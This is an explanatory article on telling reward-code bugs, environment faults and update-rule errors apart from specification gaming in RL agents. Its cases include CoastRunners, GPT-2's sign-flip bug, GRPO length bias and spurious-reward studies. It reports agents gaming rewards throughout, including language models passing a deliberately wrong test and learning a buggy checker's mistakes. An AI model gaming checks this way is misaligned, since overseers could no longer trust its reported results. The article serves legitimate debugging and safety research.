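# Telling implementation bugs apart from specification gaming in anomalous agent behavior

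## Four places a strange behavior can come from

Specification gaming occurs when an AI agent scores well on the objective its designers gave it without achieving what they wanted. An implementation bug is a programming mistake that makes the running code differ from what the designers wrote down. Either one can lead an agent to do something odd repeatedly and with apparent competence, and a video of the agent often cannot show which is the cause. The two require different repairs, so a team that guesses wrong may rewrite an objective that was fine or hunt for errors in code that matches its design.

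Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts toward actions that bring more reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behavior, gives the example of a home robot that learns to put away a mug. The robot gains reward for getting the mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it.

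The policy is the learned rule by which the agent chooses its actions; for a language model, the policy is the model itself. A rollout, often called an episode in the literature, is one recorded attempt at a task from start to finish. The computed reward is the score the running code gives a rollout, step by step or at the end, whether or not that score matches what the designers intended. The update rule is the calculation that turns rewards into changes in the policy. Training repeats a loop many times, in which the policy produces rollouts, the code scores them, and the update rule makes the better-scoring actions more likely. The designers' intent enters this process only through the objective someone wrote down at the start.

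### From a goal to a policy

The designers start with an intended goal, which is what they want the agent to achieve. They turn this goal into a written design that specifies the objective and rules. A programmer then turns the design into running code, which computes rewards inside an environment such as a simulator, a game, or a set of tests. The update rule uses those rewards to produce a policy.

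Rudner and Toner (2021) describe a shorter version of the same chain in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers. The "ideal specification" is what the designer wants, the "design specification" is the proxy objective the designer builds into the system, and the "revealed specification" is what the system does. This is a sensible simplification for policymakers, but it merges the objective as written down with the objective as implemented in code, and anyone debugging the system needs to distinguish the two.

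The longer chain can break in four places. The written design may reward something other than the intended goal, which makes it a misspecified objective. The reward code may depart from a sound design. An environment fault, either an error or an omission, may permit something the designers thought impossible. Or the update rule may turn correct rewards into the wrong changes to the agent, even though the design, the reward code and the environment are all sound. A fault in the update rule is usually an implementation bug too, but in a different file from the reward.

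### One robot, four causes

In the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe a vacuum-cleaning agent scored by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. They point out that it can maximize its score by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it all on the floor, and cleaning it up again. With a few invented details, the example covers all four faults.

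In a hypothetical example, a simulated robot is meant to clean a room with ten pieces of dirt on the floor, and each rollout lasts 100 moves. A robot that pursued this goal would collect all ten pieces and drop none. The trained robot instead picks up one piece, the piece lands back on the floor, and the cycle repeats until the rollout ends, with fifty pickups and fifty returns to the floor. The robot never touches the other nine pieces. An overhead camera films the rollout, but the robot's dust bin isn't visible from above.

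Suppose the written design awards one point per pickup and has no rule about drops. Then the loop earns 50 points and proper cleaning earns 10. The code is correct and the simulator works, so the fault is in the design. Russell and Norvig's remedy is to reward the agent for having a clean floor, for example with one point per clean square at each time step. The standard real case is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. OpenAI trained an agent on the game's own score, assuming that a high score would reflect finishing the race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) reports that the agent instead circled a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Its score was on average 20 percent above human players' and higher than it could have earned by finishing the course normally.

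Now suppose the designers anticipated this loop. Their design awards a point per pickup and, at the end of the rollout, subtracts a point for every time the robot emptied its bin onto the floor, so the loop should score 50 − 50 = 0. But the programmer forgot the subtraction, and the running code still gives the loop 50. Rereading the design won't help because the design is right, and the fix is to add the missing line of code.

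In another version, the programmer remembered the subtraction and it works, but the simulator lets dirt fall through the bottom of a closed bin when the robot brakes hard. The designers assumed that dirt in a closed bin stays there, and the code counts only the times the bin opens. The robot learns to brake hard and earns 50 points again. Here the simulator is what needs fixing. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a case from a real simulator, in which a robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

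In the last version, the design, reward code and simulator are all correct. The robot opens its bin fifty times, and the code subtracts 50 points at the end, for a total of 0. But the update rule has an off-by-one error that makes it skip the final step of every rollout, which is where the subtraction happens. The policy therefore learns from the fifty rewarded pickups and never from the subtraction, even though the training logs show it correctly.

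| What broke | Computed reward for the loop | Computed reward for cleaning the floor | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written design | 50 | 10 | Rewrite the objective |
| Reward code | 50 | 10 | Restore the missing subtraction |
| Simulator | 50 | 10 | Make the closed bin hold dirt |
| Update rule | 0 | 10 | Include the final step |

The film is the same in every row. A team that relies on the film will probably blame the design, because the robot looks so much like the textbook example, and might raise the penalty for a drop from one point to five. That would change nothing if the cause were the subtraction missing from the code, the leaking bin, or the skipped final step. Switching to a reward for clean floor at every time step would probably stop the loop in all four versions, but it would leave the leaking bin and the faulty update rule in place for the next experiment.

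Mistakes at the end of a rollout are common enough to have their own literature. Many update rules do not wait for the whole rollout. After each step they compute a target for how good the previous state was, and they use an estimate of what is still to come:

- at a real ending, target = *r*
- otherwise, target = *r* + γ · *v*(next state)

Here *r* is the reward just received, *v* is the estimated value of a state, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Training sometimes stops each rollout after a fixed time only to give the agent a fresh start. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, call it a common mistake to treat such a stop as a real ending. The code then uses the first formula where it should use the second, and the agent learns as if no rewards could follow the time limit. When they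 corrected this for a simulated one-legged hopper, an agent trained on rollouts of only 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes a related problem that does produce loops. It studies agents that learn by imitating an expert, where a second network rewards them for resembling the expert. In one common version, that reward is never negative, while the algorithm implicitly assigns zero to everything after the task ends, so an agent that finishes gives up all further reward. In the paper's smallest example, the expert goes from a first state to a second and then to the goal. With the values given, this direct route earns about 0.77, while a route that doubles back once before finishing earns about 1.06. This unintended incentive to delay comes from how the algorithm treats the end of a task, and it could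 be classified about equally well as a problem with the reward or with the learning algorithm.

### Does the behavior pay?

The table suggests first testing whether the strange behavior earns more computed reward than the intended behavior would. This requires some rollouts of each, scored by the same running code. If the policy never produces the intended behavior, a person or a script can supply it.

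If the strange behavior does not score higher than the intended behavior, it is not gaming. The objective, as the code computes it, favors what the designers wanted, and the agent is failing to do it. For example, the robot with the faulty update rule scores 0 where cleaning scores 10. In other cases, training may have stopped too early or settled on a mediocre policy, as often happens in reinforcement learning.

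Goal misgeneralization falls outside the four-way division. DeepMind (2022) uses the term for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, which can happen even when the specification in training was correct. For example, a robot that trained only in rooms where all the dirt lay by the door might learn to go to the door. No part of the process failed during training, but the dirt was by the door in every rollout, so going to either one looked the same.

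If the strange behavior does earn more, the test has ruled out much less than people tend to think. The loop earns 50 points whether the cause is a bad design, a missing line of code or a leaking bin. A high reward shows that the agent is good at collecting the reward the code computes, but not whether the code computes the right thing. So the result alone doesn't show that the agent has found a loophole in the objective or that the objective needs rethinking.

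Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, measured how far reward can diverge from correctness when the program that checks answers has a bug. Checking programs now often supply the reward when language models train on mathematics or coding. The experiments were small and artificial, using simple arithmetic tasks, deliberately planted bugs, and a basic search over answer templates in place of a real language model. One buggy mathematics checker accepted an answer if the first number in it was correct. Across ten runs, it accepted about 83 percent of the wrong answers it saw. When the search used this checker as its reward, it finished with an average reward of 0.967, but a stricter checker judged only 15 percent of the answers correct. When the stricter checker supplied the reward, the average reward and the fraction of answers judged correct were both 0.762.

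The bug was also easy to find. In 94 of 100 trials, two queries to the buggy mathematics checker were enough to find a wrong answer that it rewarded. That figure depends on a fixed pool of templates, so it is not an estimate of the rate in real training. Still, an agent can learn the checker's mistakes without access to its code.

A bug is a departure from a written design, so whether a behavior counts as one depends on the design. Ray's work includes an example in which the open-source checker math-verify accepted all ten test answers where the correct value appeared somewhere in the prose but was not marked as the final answer. Ray calls this a mismatch with a stricter rule about final answers, which seems right, since the same behavior would be correct under a looser rule. If a project has no written design apart from its code, people have to rely on what they remember intending to tell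 a coding error from a misspecified objective.

### A definition that leaves out the cause

The test has a mathematical counterpart. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, the usual name for specification gaming that an agent learns from a reward. They take two reward functions, say the true one, R₁, and the proxy the agent trains on, R₂. Write J(π) for the total reward a policy π can expect, with a subscript for which reward function does the counting. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

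J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy and a true reward are hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The paper's example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the true rewards are 1 and 2, so the pair is hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it leaves out the kitchen but never scores a worse job above a better one.

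The test in the previous section checks this inequality for one pair of policies, the observed behavior and the intended one. Checking a specific pair is worthwhile because almost every proxy is hackable in general. Skalse and colleagues proved that when an agent can choose among all policies, including partly random ones, two reward functions avoid being hackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that knowing a proxy is hackable does not settle whether the policy that training produces will be good or bad.

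A newer definition is based on the outcome instead, which is closer to what an investigator sees. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) adopts this definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. Under it, hacking occurs when a policy trained on a proxy that correlates with the true reward ends up with less true reward than some reference policy.

Neither definition covers how the two rewards came to differ. The inequalities would be the same whether R₂ was a bad design coded correctly or a good design with a line of code missing. Skalse and colleagues also hold the environment fixed, so their scheme has no separate category for a leaking dust bin.

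*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) keeps the reward fixed and compares two versions of the environment's rules for what happens after each action, such as the simulator's version and the real one. The pair is exploitable if a policy π scores higher than another policy π′ under one version and lower under the other. The paper proves that for every such reversal, there is a reward function that would reverse the ranking of the same two policies in the correct environment. An environment fault can therefore always be redescribed as a reward fault, at least in theory. The converse is false, because in a task where the next state never affects any policy's score, two reward functions can still rank policies differently, but changing the environment's rules cannot reverse a ranking.

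It can be hard to say whether a loophole lies in the reward or in the environment. The dust bin's leak, for example, is a simulator error, but one could equally say that the designers should have penalized dirt on the floor, however it got there, rather than openings of the bin.

### What researchers call it

Usage of the term "specification gaming" varies. Krakovna and colleagues define it as behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In their leading example, an agent was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block over. They also count the sliding robot and other exploits of simulator bugs as gaming, because they take the task specification to include the training environment as well as the reward. They think the deeper fault in such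 cases is the designers' false assumption about the simulator's physics. Rudner and Toner also count exploits of simulator bugs as gaming. Krakovna and colleagues exclude flaws in the learning algorithm, so the robot with the faulty update rule is not gaming even under their broad definition.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) separates two kinds of cases that Krakovna and colleagues do not. It collects stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures by selecting the ones with the best scores. It classes cases where the score was a poor statement of the goal as "misspecified fitness functions", and cases where evolution exploited an unknown software or hardware bug as "unintended debugging".

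Dharna and colleagues (August 2026) treat reward hacking and specification gaming as the same thing and divide it into flawed rewards and insufficiently constrained environments, depending largely on which one needs fixing. They call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because rewards and environments jointly specify a task. In an early version of a simulated hide-and-seek game, for example, the play area had no edges, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the play area and also penalized agents for leaving it. Dharna and colleagues classify this as an environment problem but admit that it could easily have been classified as a reward problem.

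The broad usage seems to be prevailing for language models. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, count an action as gaming if the model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function. In one of their setups, a coding problem includes a test that expects a wrong output, and a model games the problem by submitting code that passes every test, including the wrong one. The error in the test is what makes this gaming possible. They also note that some people use "reward hacking" only for what happens during training, while others use it for any exploitation of an evaluation, whether or not it happens during training.

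The usage sometimes shifts within a single paper. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) introduces specification gaming as another name for reward hacking, then a paragraph later lists it as one of six kinds of reward hacking. The list puts exploiting a bug in the reward code under "reward tampering" and exploiting a physics glitch under "exploitation patterns". So the robot whose programmer forgot the subtraction is tampering with its reward according to Shihab and colleagues, and debugging its own software according to Lehman and colleagues. Krakovna and colleagues would probably say it is gaming its specification.

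## GPT-2 and the reversed reward, 2019

In 2019, a team at OpenAI was training GPT-2, a language model that continues whatever text it receives, to write more cheerfully. One training run produced a model that continued every passage, even innocent ones, with fluent, sexually explicit text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) attributes this behavior to a sign error in the code.

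### The reward as designed

Nobody had a formula for scoring how cheerful a text is, so the team learned one from human judgments. GPT-2 received a short passage from a book and wrote continuations of 24 tokens (words or word fragments). Paid labelers saw four continuations at a time and picked the most positive and happy one. The team used these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives a continuation a higher score *r* the more likely people are to choose it. The team then trained GPT-2 with reinforcement learning to write continuations with high scores. Researchers now call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

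A reward model's scores are reliable only for text similar to what it saw in training, and a policy trained on the score alone soon starts producing text unlike it. Ziegler and colleagues showed this with a simpler scorer, a classifier trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. When trained on that score alone, the policy answered different passages with the same string, which began "These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier rated such output 99.97 percent positive.

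The team therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The full reward was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here *x* is the passage and *y* the continuation. π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives *y*, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If both models are equally likely to write *y*, the logarithm is 0 and there is no penalty. If the model being trained is a thousand times more likely to write it, the logarithm is about 6.9. The average of this logarithm over the outputs of the model being trained is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so researchers call the term the KL penalty. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most RLHF implementations still use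 a version of it as of 2026.

For GPT-2, the KL penalty was also part of the task. The labelers judged only the tone, and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

### What each sign does

A refactor, which reorganizes code and should leave its behavior unchanged, introduced the bug. Ziegler and colleagues write that the bug flipped the sign of the reward, which would usually produce incoherent text, but that it also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. They did not publish the faulty code. Their account makes sense if "the reward" means all of R, including the penalty, because reversing *r* alone would have left the penalty working and the text coherent.

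An example with invented scores shows the effect of each reversal. Suppose β is 0.1 and the logarithm for each of two fluent continuations is 10, the team's target for average drift on this task. The penalty for each is then 1. Now suppose the original model gives each of the 24 tokens in a string of gibberish a probability of one in 100,000, while the trained model is almost certain to write the string. The logarithm is then about 276 and the penalty about 28.

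| Continuation | As designed: r − penalty | Whole reward reversed: −r + penalty | Penalty reversed as well: −r − penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful sentence (r = 2, penalty 1) | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Explicit sentence (r = −3, penalty 1) | −4 | 4 | 2 |
| Gibberish (r = 0, penalty 28) | −28 | 28 | −28 |

When only the whole reward is reversed, gibberish easily earns the highest reward, because the penalty becomes a bonus for writing things the original model would almost never write. The second reversal turns the bonus back into a penalty but leaves the score reversed. Gibberish then earns the lowest reward again, and a fluent sentence that labelers would reject earns the highest.

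The double reversal would also have hidden the bug from a common check. The team adjusted β automatically, raising it when the model drifted further than the target and lowering it when the model stayed closer. With the first reversal alone, raising β would have increased the bonus for drifting and pushed the model further from the target. With both, the adjustment would have worked normally and held the drift near its target. The buggy run would probably have passed the check that Lambert recommends in *Lecture 4* for debugging this kind of training, which is that the KL divergence rises gradually and does not explode.

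Most sign errors are easier to spot than this one. In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a forum discussion of the case, one commenter said they had made the same mistake many times and their systems had simply failed to learn. But GPT-2 could already write before this training began, and the penalty preserved that ability.

OpenAI used an update rule called PPO and included the KL penalty in the reward. Lambert contrasts this with GRPO, a newer update rule that keeps the penalty separate from the reward. In newer systems that use GRPO, reversing only the reward should leave the penalty intact and the text fluent.

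### Why the text was explicit

The reversed score trained the model to write what labelers would reject, which depended on their instructions. Ziegler and colleagues had told labelers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as "strongly negative" and not to choose it even if its attitude was positive. A gloomy sentence could still win if the other three were gloomier, but an explicit sentence should have lost to any clean one. The reward model therefore probably learned to give explicit text its lowest scores, which the bug turned into the highest.

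The bug therefore caused a rule meant to exclude this material to select for it. If the instructions had singled out insults instead, the same bug might well have produced a model that wrote insults. The rule also covered other offensive content, and the paper doesn't explain why the model produced explicit text in particular.

### A bad goal from a sound design

This looks a lot like specification gaming. The model did the same strange thing on every passage, did it skillfully, and earned more computed reward than it would have for cheerful text. Someone who had only the outputs and the reward curve might reasonably have suspected careless labelers, vague instructions or a reward model with a loophole. They might then have paid for new labels, which would not have helped.

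The written design was fine, but a coding mistake gave the model a bad goal, which it pursued competently. Fluent output and a high computed reward therefore show that the optimization worked, not that the code is correct.

*The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a 2024 video script by Jai and Writer, explains the two reversals clearly but classifies the case as "outer misalignment", meaning that the designers failed to correctly specify what they wanted. That label fits only if the running code counts as the specification. OpenAI's team had specified the right thing, and rewriting the specification would not have fixed the bug.

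The same paper also describes a problem in the objective itself. The team trained GPT-2 to summarize, and told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy but said nothing about copying. The resulting models copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time on news articles. Labelers preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of the posts and 84 percent of the articles. The team disagreed with the labelers in OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), and found that the human summaries captured the overall message better. The team suspected that labelers were saving time by looking for copied sentences.

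In the summarization runs, the reward matched the labelers' choices, but the team disagreed with both. In the explicit-text run, the team and the labelers agreed about what was bad, but the sign of the reward was reversed. An investigator can tell these two cases apart by comparing the labelers' judgments with the reward.

### How the team noticed

Ziegler and colleagues were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only once training had finished. They don't mention a mistaken first diagnosis, and they don't say how long the run lasted, how they traced the fault, or whether they repeated the run with the signs corrected. The main evidence for the diagnosis is therefore the word of the people who had the code. That is fairly good evidence, especially since the doubly reversed formula rewards exactly this behavior.

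Labelers may well have noticed the problem first, since in some of the project's runs they rated fresh outputs while training continued. But the labeling system sent back only the number of the continuation they chose, so they could not use it to report a problem. If they were rating this run, their disapproval would have made the outputs worse, because the reward model would have learned more exactly what they disliked and the reversed reward would have favored it. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" suggests that letting any labeler stop the training could have prevented the incident, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker halt an assembly line.

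OpenAI also found runs of this kind hard to debug, because the software collected labels, trained the reward model and trained the policy all at once, which made it awkward to examine one component in isolation. The team planned to work in batches from then on, freezing the reward model while the policy trained.

### Two checks that would have exposed it

The simplest check is to run a few hand-picked texts whose ranking nobody would dispute, such as a cheerful continuation, a gloomy one and an explicit one, through the code that supplies rewards during training. The rewards should match that ranking. With the bug, the explicit text would have received the highest reward. The check needs the live training code because the reward model itself was working, and scoring the texts with that alone would have shown nothing wrong.

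Running this check only at the start of training can miss an error in the penalty. The model being trained and the original are still identical then, so the logarithm is 0 for every text and its sign makes no difference. Testing the penalty requires a piece of gibberish and either a partly trained model or made-up probabilities.

A few numbers from running code can help locate a sign error, as a later reproduction of OpenAI's code shows. ICLR Blogposts' *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* explains the total reward as the score plus the KL term, without the minus sign, which taken literally would reward drift. But in one of the post's sample results, the score is −0.48, the drift is 11.37 and the total reward is −0.82. The total is lower than the score by 0.34, or 0.03 times the drift, so the code subtracts the penalty and only the explanation has the wrong sign.

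The other check is whether labelers' preference for the trained model rises and falls with the reward. When Ziegler and colleagues collected labels during training, they also had labelers compare the current model's outputs with the original model's. In a successful sentiment experiment, labelers preferred the trained model 88 percent of the time. In the buggy run, that rate should have fallen toward zero while the computed reward rose. Labels typically came back within about 30 minutes, so an automatic alarm could have stopped the run overnight. The alarm would not identify the cause, because a policy that exploits a flawed reward model can also earn more reward while people like its output less. The hand-picked texts would then help distinguish a reversed sign from a flawed reward model.

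Some teams now run a much larger version of the first check. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes training a model to reason in Greek, using a reward that must pass 28 adversarial test cases before any rollout. One case is fluent Greek filler that contains no computation. Building the tests exposed three exploits in the draft reward, including one that gave such filler full marks.

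The tests used hand-picked examples, which normally come with all their inputs, so they could not catch an input that never reached the reward. In a pilot run, the code called the reward without the instruction that one part needed, and that part silently scored zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists a similar trap, in which a missing reward silently becomes a zero. The Greek project's training code now won't start if the relevant data contain no instructions, and it checks after training that the instructions reached the reward. Tests on hand-picked examples also don't check the update rule, which can be wrong even when every reward is right.

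## Reasoning models whose wrong answers grew longer, 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without first imitating worked solutions. Its answers grew steadily longer during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes this as the model learning to solve problems with "more thinking time", and many people who reproduced the effect interpreted it the same way. In March, Liu, Chen and colleagues argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that part of the growth might come from the update rule, which discouraged long wrong answers less than short ones.

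DeepSeek's reading was natural. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and the output followed a set format, not on length. As the answers lengthened, the model's score on AIME, a hard American high-school math competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. In one rollout, the model broke off with "Wait, wait" and rechecked its algebra, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment".

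### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an update rule that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older rule, PPO, usually needs a second large network to estimate how well an answer is likely to turn out. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question, 16 in R1-Zero's case, and compares them with each other.

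Each answer *i* receives a reward Rᵢ. Its advantage is how far that reward lies above or below the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a group has four answers, two right with reward 1 and two wrong with reward 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including the correct steps in a wrong solution. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

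Leaving out the KL penalty, the rule then adjusts the model to increase

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ )

Here G is the number of answers in the group and |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer *i*. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the probability the updated model gives token *t*, divided by the probability the model gave it when it wrote the answer. The clip term limits how much one round of updates can change these probabilities. With ε at 0.2, raising a token's probability by more than 20 percent in a good answer, or lowering it by more than 20 percent in a bad one, doesn't improve the objective any further.

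### What dividing by length does

The factor 1/|oᵢ| averages over each answer's tokens. In the example, suppose one right answer and one wrong answer have 100 tokens each, and the other two have 1,000 each.

| Answer | Advantage | Weight per token in GRPO | Weight per token when dividing by a constant 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
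| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

The log-probability of an answer is the sum over its tokens, and the standard derivation multiplies that whole sum by the advantage. GRPO also divides by the answer's length, so both wrong answers lose 1 point in total. This makes the push against the 1,000-token wrong answer ten times weaker than it should be compared with the push against the short one. The division also reinforces short right answers more than long ones. The model should therefore drift toward shorter answers when it is right and longer answers when it is wrong.

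A wrong answer earns a reward of 0 whatever its length, so padding it doesn't increase the reward. This differs from a model writing long, heavily formatted answers because a grader scores them higher. It is more like the cleaning robot whose update rule skipped the last step, because inspecting the rewards would reveal no error.

Liu and colleagues also objected to dividing by the standard deviation, because this gives very easy and very hard questions more weight without good reason. If only one answer in eight is right, the standard deviation is about 0.33, compared with 0.5 when half are right, so the question gets about one and a half times as much weight.

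### The corrected rule

Their replacement, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), drops the standard deviation and divides by a constant, such as the maximum answer length. To test it, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, with each rule, using the same mathematics questions and reward.

Answers grew longer as reward rose under both rules. After reward began to level off, they kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five test sets, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave substantially shorter wrong answers and was about as accurate. A Llama model with extra mathematics training showed a similar difference in length.

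This is good evidence that the update rule caused some of the growth, since the reward never changed. It is weaker evidence that the division by length was responsible, because Dr. GRPO also removes a term that gives extra weight to very hard questions, and that weighting could plausibly affect length too. The team also used Dr. GRPO to train a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which reached 43.3 percent on AIME 2024, a record for its size at the time. But the competing models differed in their training data and other settings, so the record doesn't show that the new rule improves accuracy.

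### What remains of the "thinking time" reading

The length-bias explanation fits R1-Zero less well than it fits the small models. Liu and colleagues ran R1-Zero and the model it started from on 500 mathematics questions and measured the answers in characters. Right answers had grown from an average of 621 to 4,965 and wrong ones from 1,039 to 8,206, both about eightfold. If the division by length were the main cause, wrong answers should have grown by a larger factor than right ones. Training that lengthens wrong answers could also lengthen right ones, because a model can't predict with certainty which answers will be wrong, but that would be a much less direct effect. Liu and colleagues suggest that wrong answers are longer on average because they tend to come from harder questions.

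R1-Zero's training may not have divided by length. The formula in *DeepSeekMath* does, but the one in *DeepSeek-R1* uses the probability of the whole answer and doesn't divide by length. Confirming which version the company ran would require DeepSeek's code.

There is some direct evidence that the length was useful. Late in training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. Presumably some answers that the old limit would have cut off now reached the right result. The evidence for the "aha moment" is weaker. Liu and colleagues found that the starting model already wrote phrases like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero wrote them more often, but for nearly half of the questions they checked, its answers with self-correction were no more accurate than its answers without it.

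Work from 2026 generally finds that the bias is real but modest. *R²PO* (2026) measured answers to 100 grade-school problems after a short run of GRPO. Wrong answers had grown from 281 to 295 tokens, while right ones had stayed at 212. This growth is in the predicted direction but small enough to be noise. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found a large gap between wrong and right answers in another small model trained with GRPO's averaging. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the pushes from right and wrong answers roughly balance in GRPO, so the bias does not affect training very much. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a later rule that also divides by length.

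Some of the growth in length in 2025 probably reflected useful reasoning, and in R1-Zero perhaps most of it did. But a rising length curve alone is poor evidence of better reasoning, because a change to the averaging can alter the curve's shape.

### A bug or a design error?

Liu and colleagues then examined five popular open-source implementations of PPO. All five divided by answer length, although the PPO formula, as they write it, does not. They suspect the practice came from pretraining, the earlier stage when a model learns from large amounts of text. In pretraining, programmers pack text into blocks of equal length, so averaging over tokens means dividing by a constant, which does no harm. In reinforcement learning, answers vary in length, so the same code introduces a bias.

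By the definitions used here, the five PPO programs have an implementation bug, because the code departs from the written design. GRPO's division by length is a design error, because it is in the published formula and code that includes it implements that formula correctly. The reward is correct in both cases, so neither is a misspecified objective.

The two can be hard to tell apart. *DeepSeekMath* also prints a formula for PPO, and that version does divide by length, so a programmer who followed it would have no bug to fix. Only the standard derivation shows that the formula itself is biased. Other teams have since averaged differently. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), for example, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token in a group the same weight.

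### Higher scores from random rewards

A second finding raised more doubts about what this kind of training teaches. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual reward with worse and worse substitutes. They tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where it scored 49.4 percent before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
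|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The wrong-answer reward is easier to explain than the coin flip. The model itself often gave the wrong answers that were rewarded, many of them were close to correct, and the model still had to give a readable final answer to earn the reward. The coin flip rewards right and wrong answers equally often, so the average advantage is zero and the model can learn nothing about mathematics from it.

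Shao and colleagues proposed that the training had amplified a habit the model already had. Before training, 65 percent of its answers included Python code with made-up output, since the model could not run code. Those answers were right 60.9 percent of the time, against 28 percent for the rest. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code eventually reached 95.6 percent. Starting each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the untrained model's score by 15 points, which is strong evidence that the habit matters.

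With the same rewards, the Llama and OLMo models that the team tried barely improved or got worse. None of them had a comparable habit of using code well.

The proposed explanation for how random rewards could strengthen a habit is clipping, which limits how far an update can raise a token's probability. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 would reach it only at 1.08, which is impossible for a probability. The limit therefore restrains rare tokens but not common ones, so random pushes no longer cancel out. When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in three different ways, the reliable gain disappeared, although some unclipped runs still improved by chance. The first version of their paper left the exact mechanism open, but the revised abstract of February 2026 gives clipping as the main explanation.

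### Disputes over the cause

Results from Oertell, Zhan and colleagues support the idea that the update rule is responsible, but not that random rewards reliably help. With random rewards, simpler update rules left performance flat, while PPO and GRPO moved it considerably in either direction. GRPO also drifted toward initially likely choices in a toy problem that didn't involve language.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the role of clipping. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens, and scores often rose when clipping was off and sometimes fell when it was on. They also calculate that the ordinary training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. I find that calculation less persuasive than the runs, because under random rewards the ordinary signal averages out to zero over many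 steps, but a small constant bias does not.

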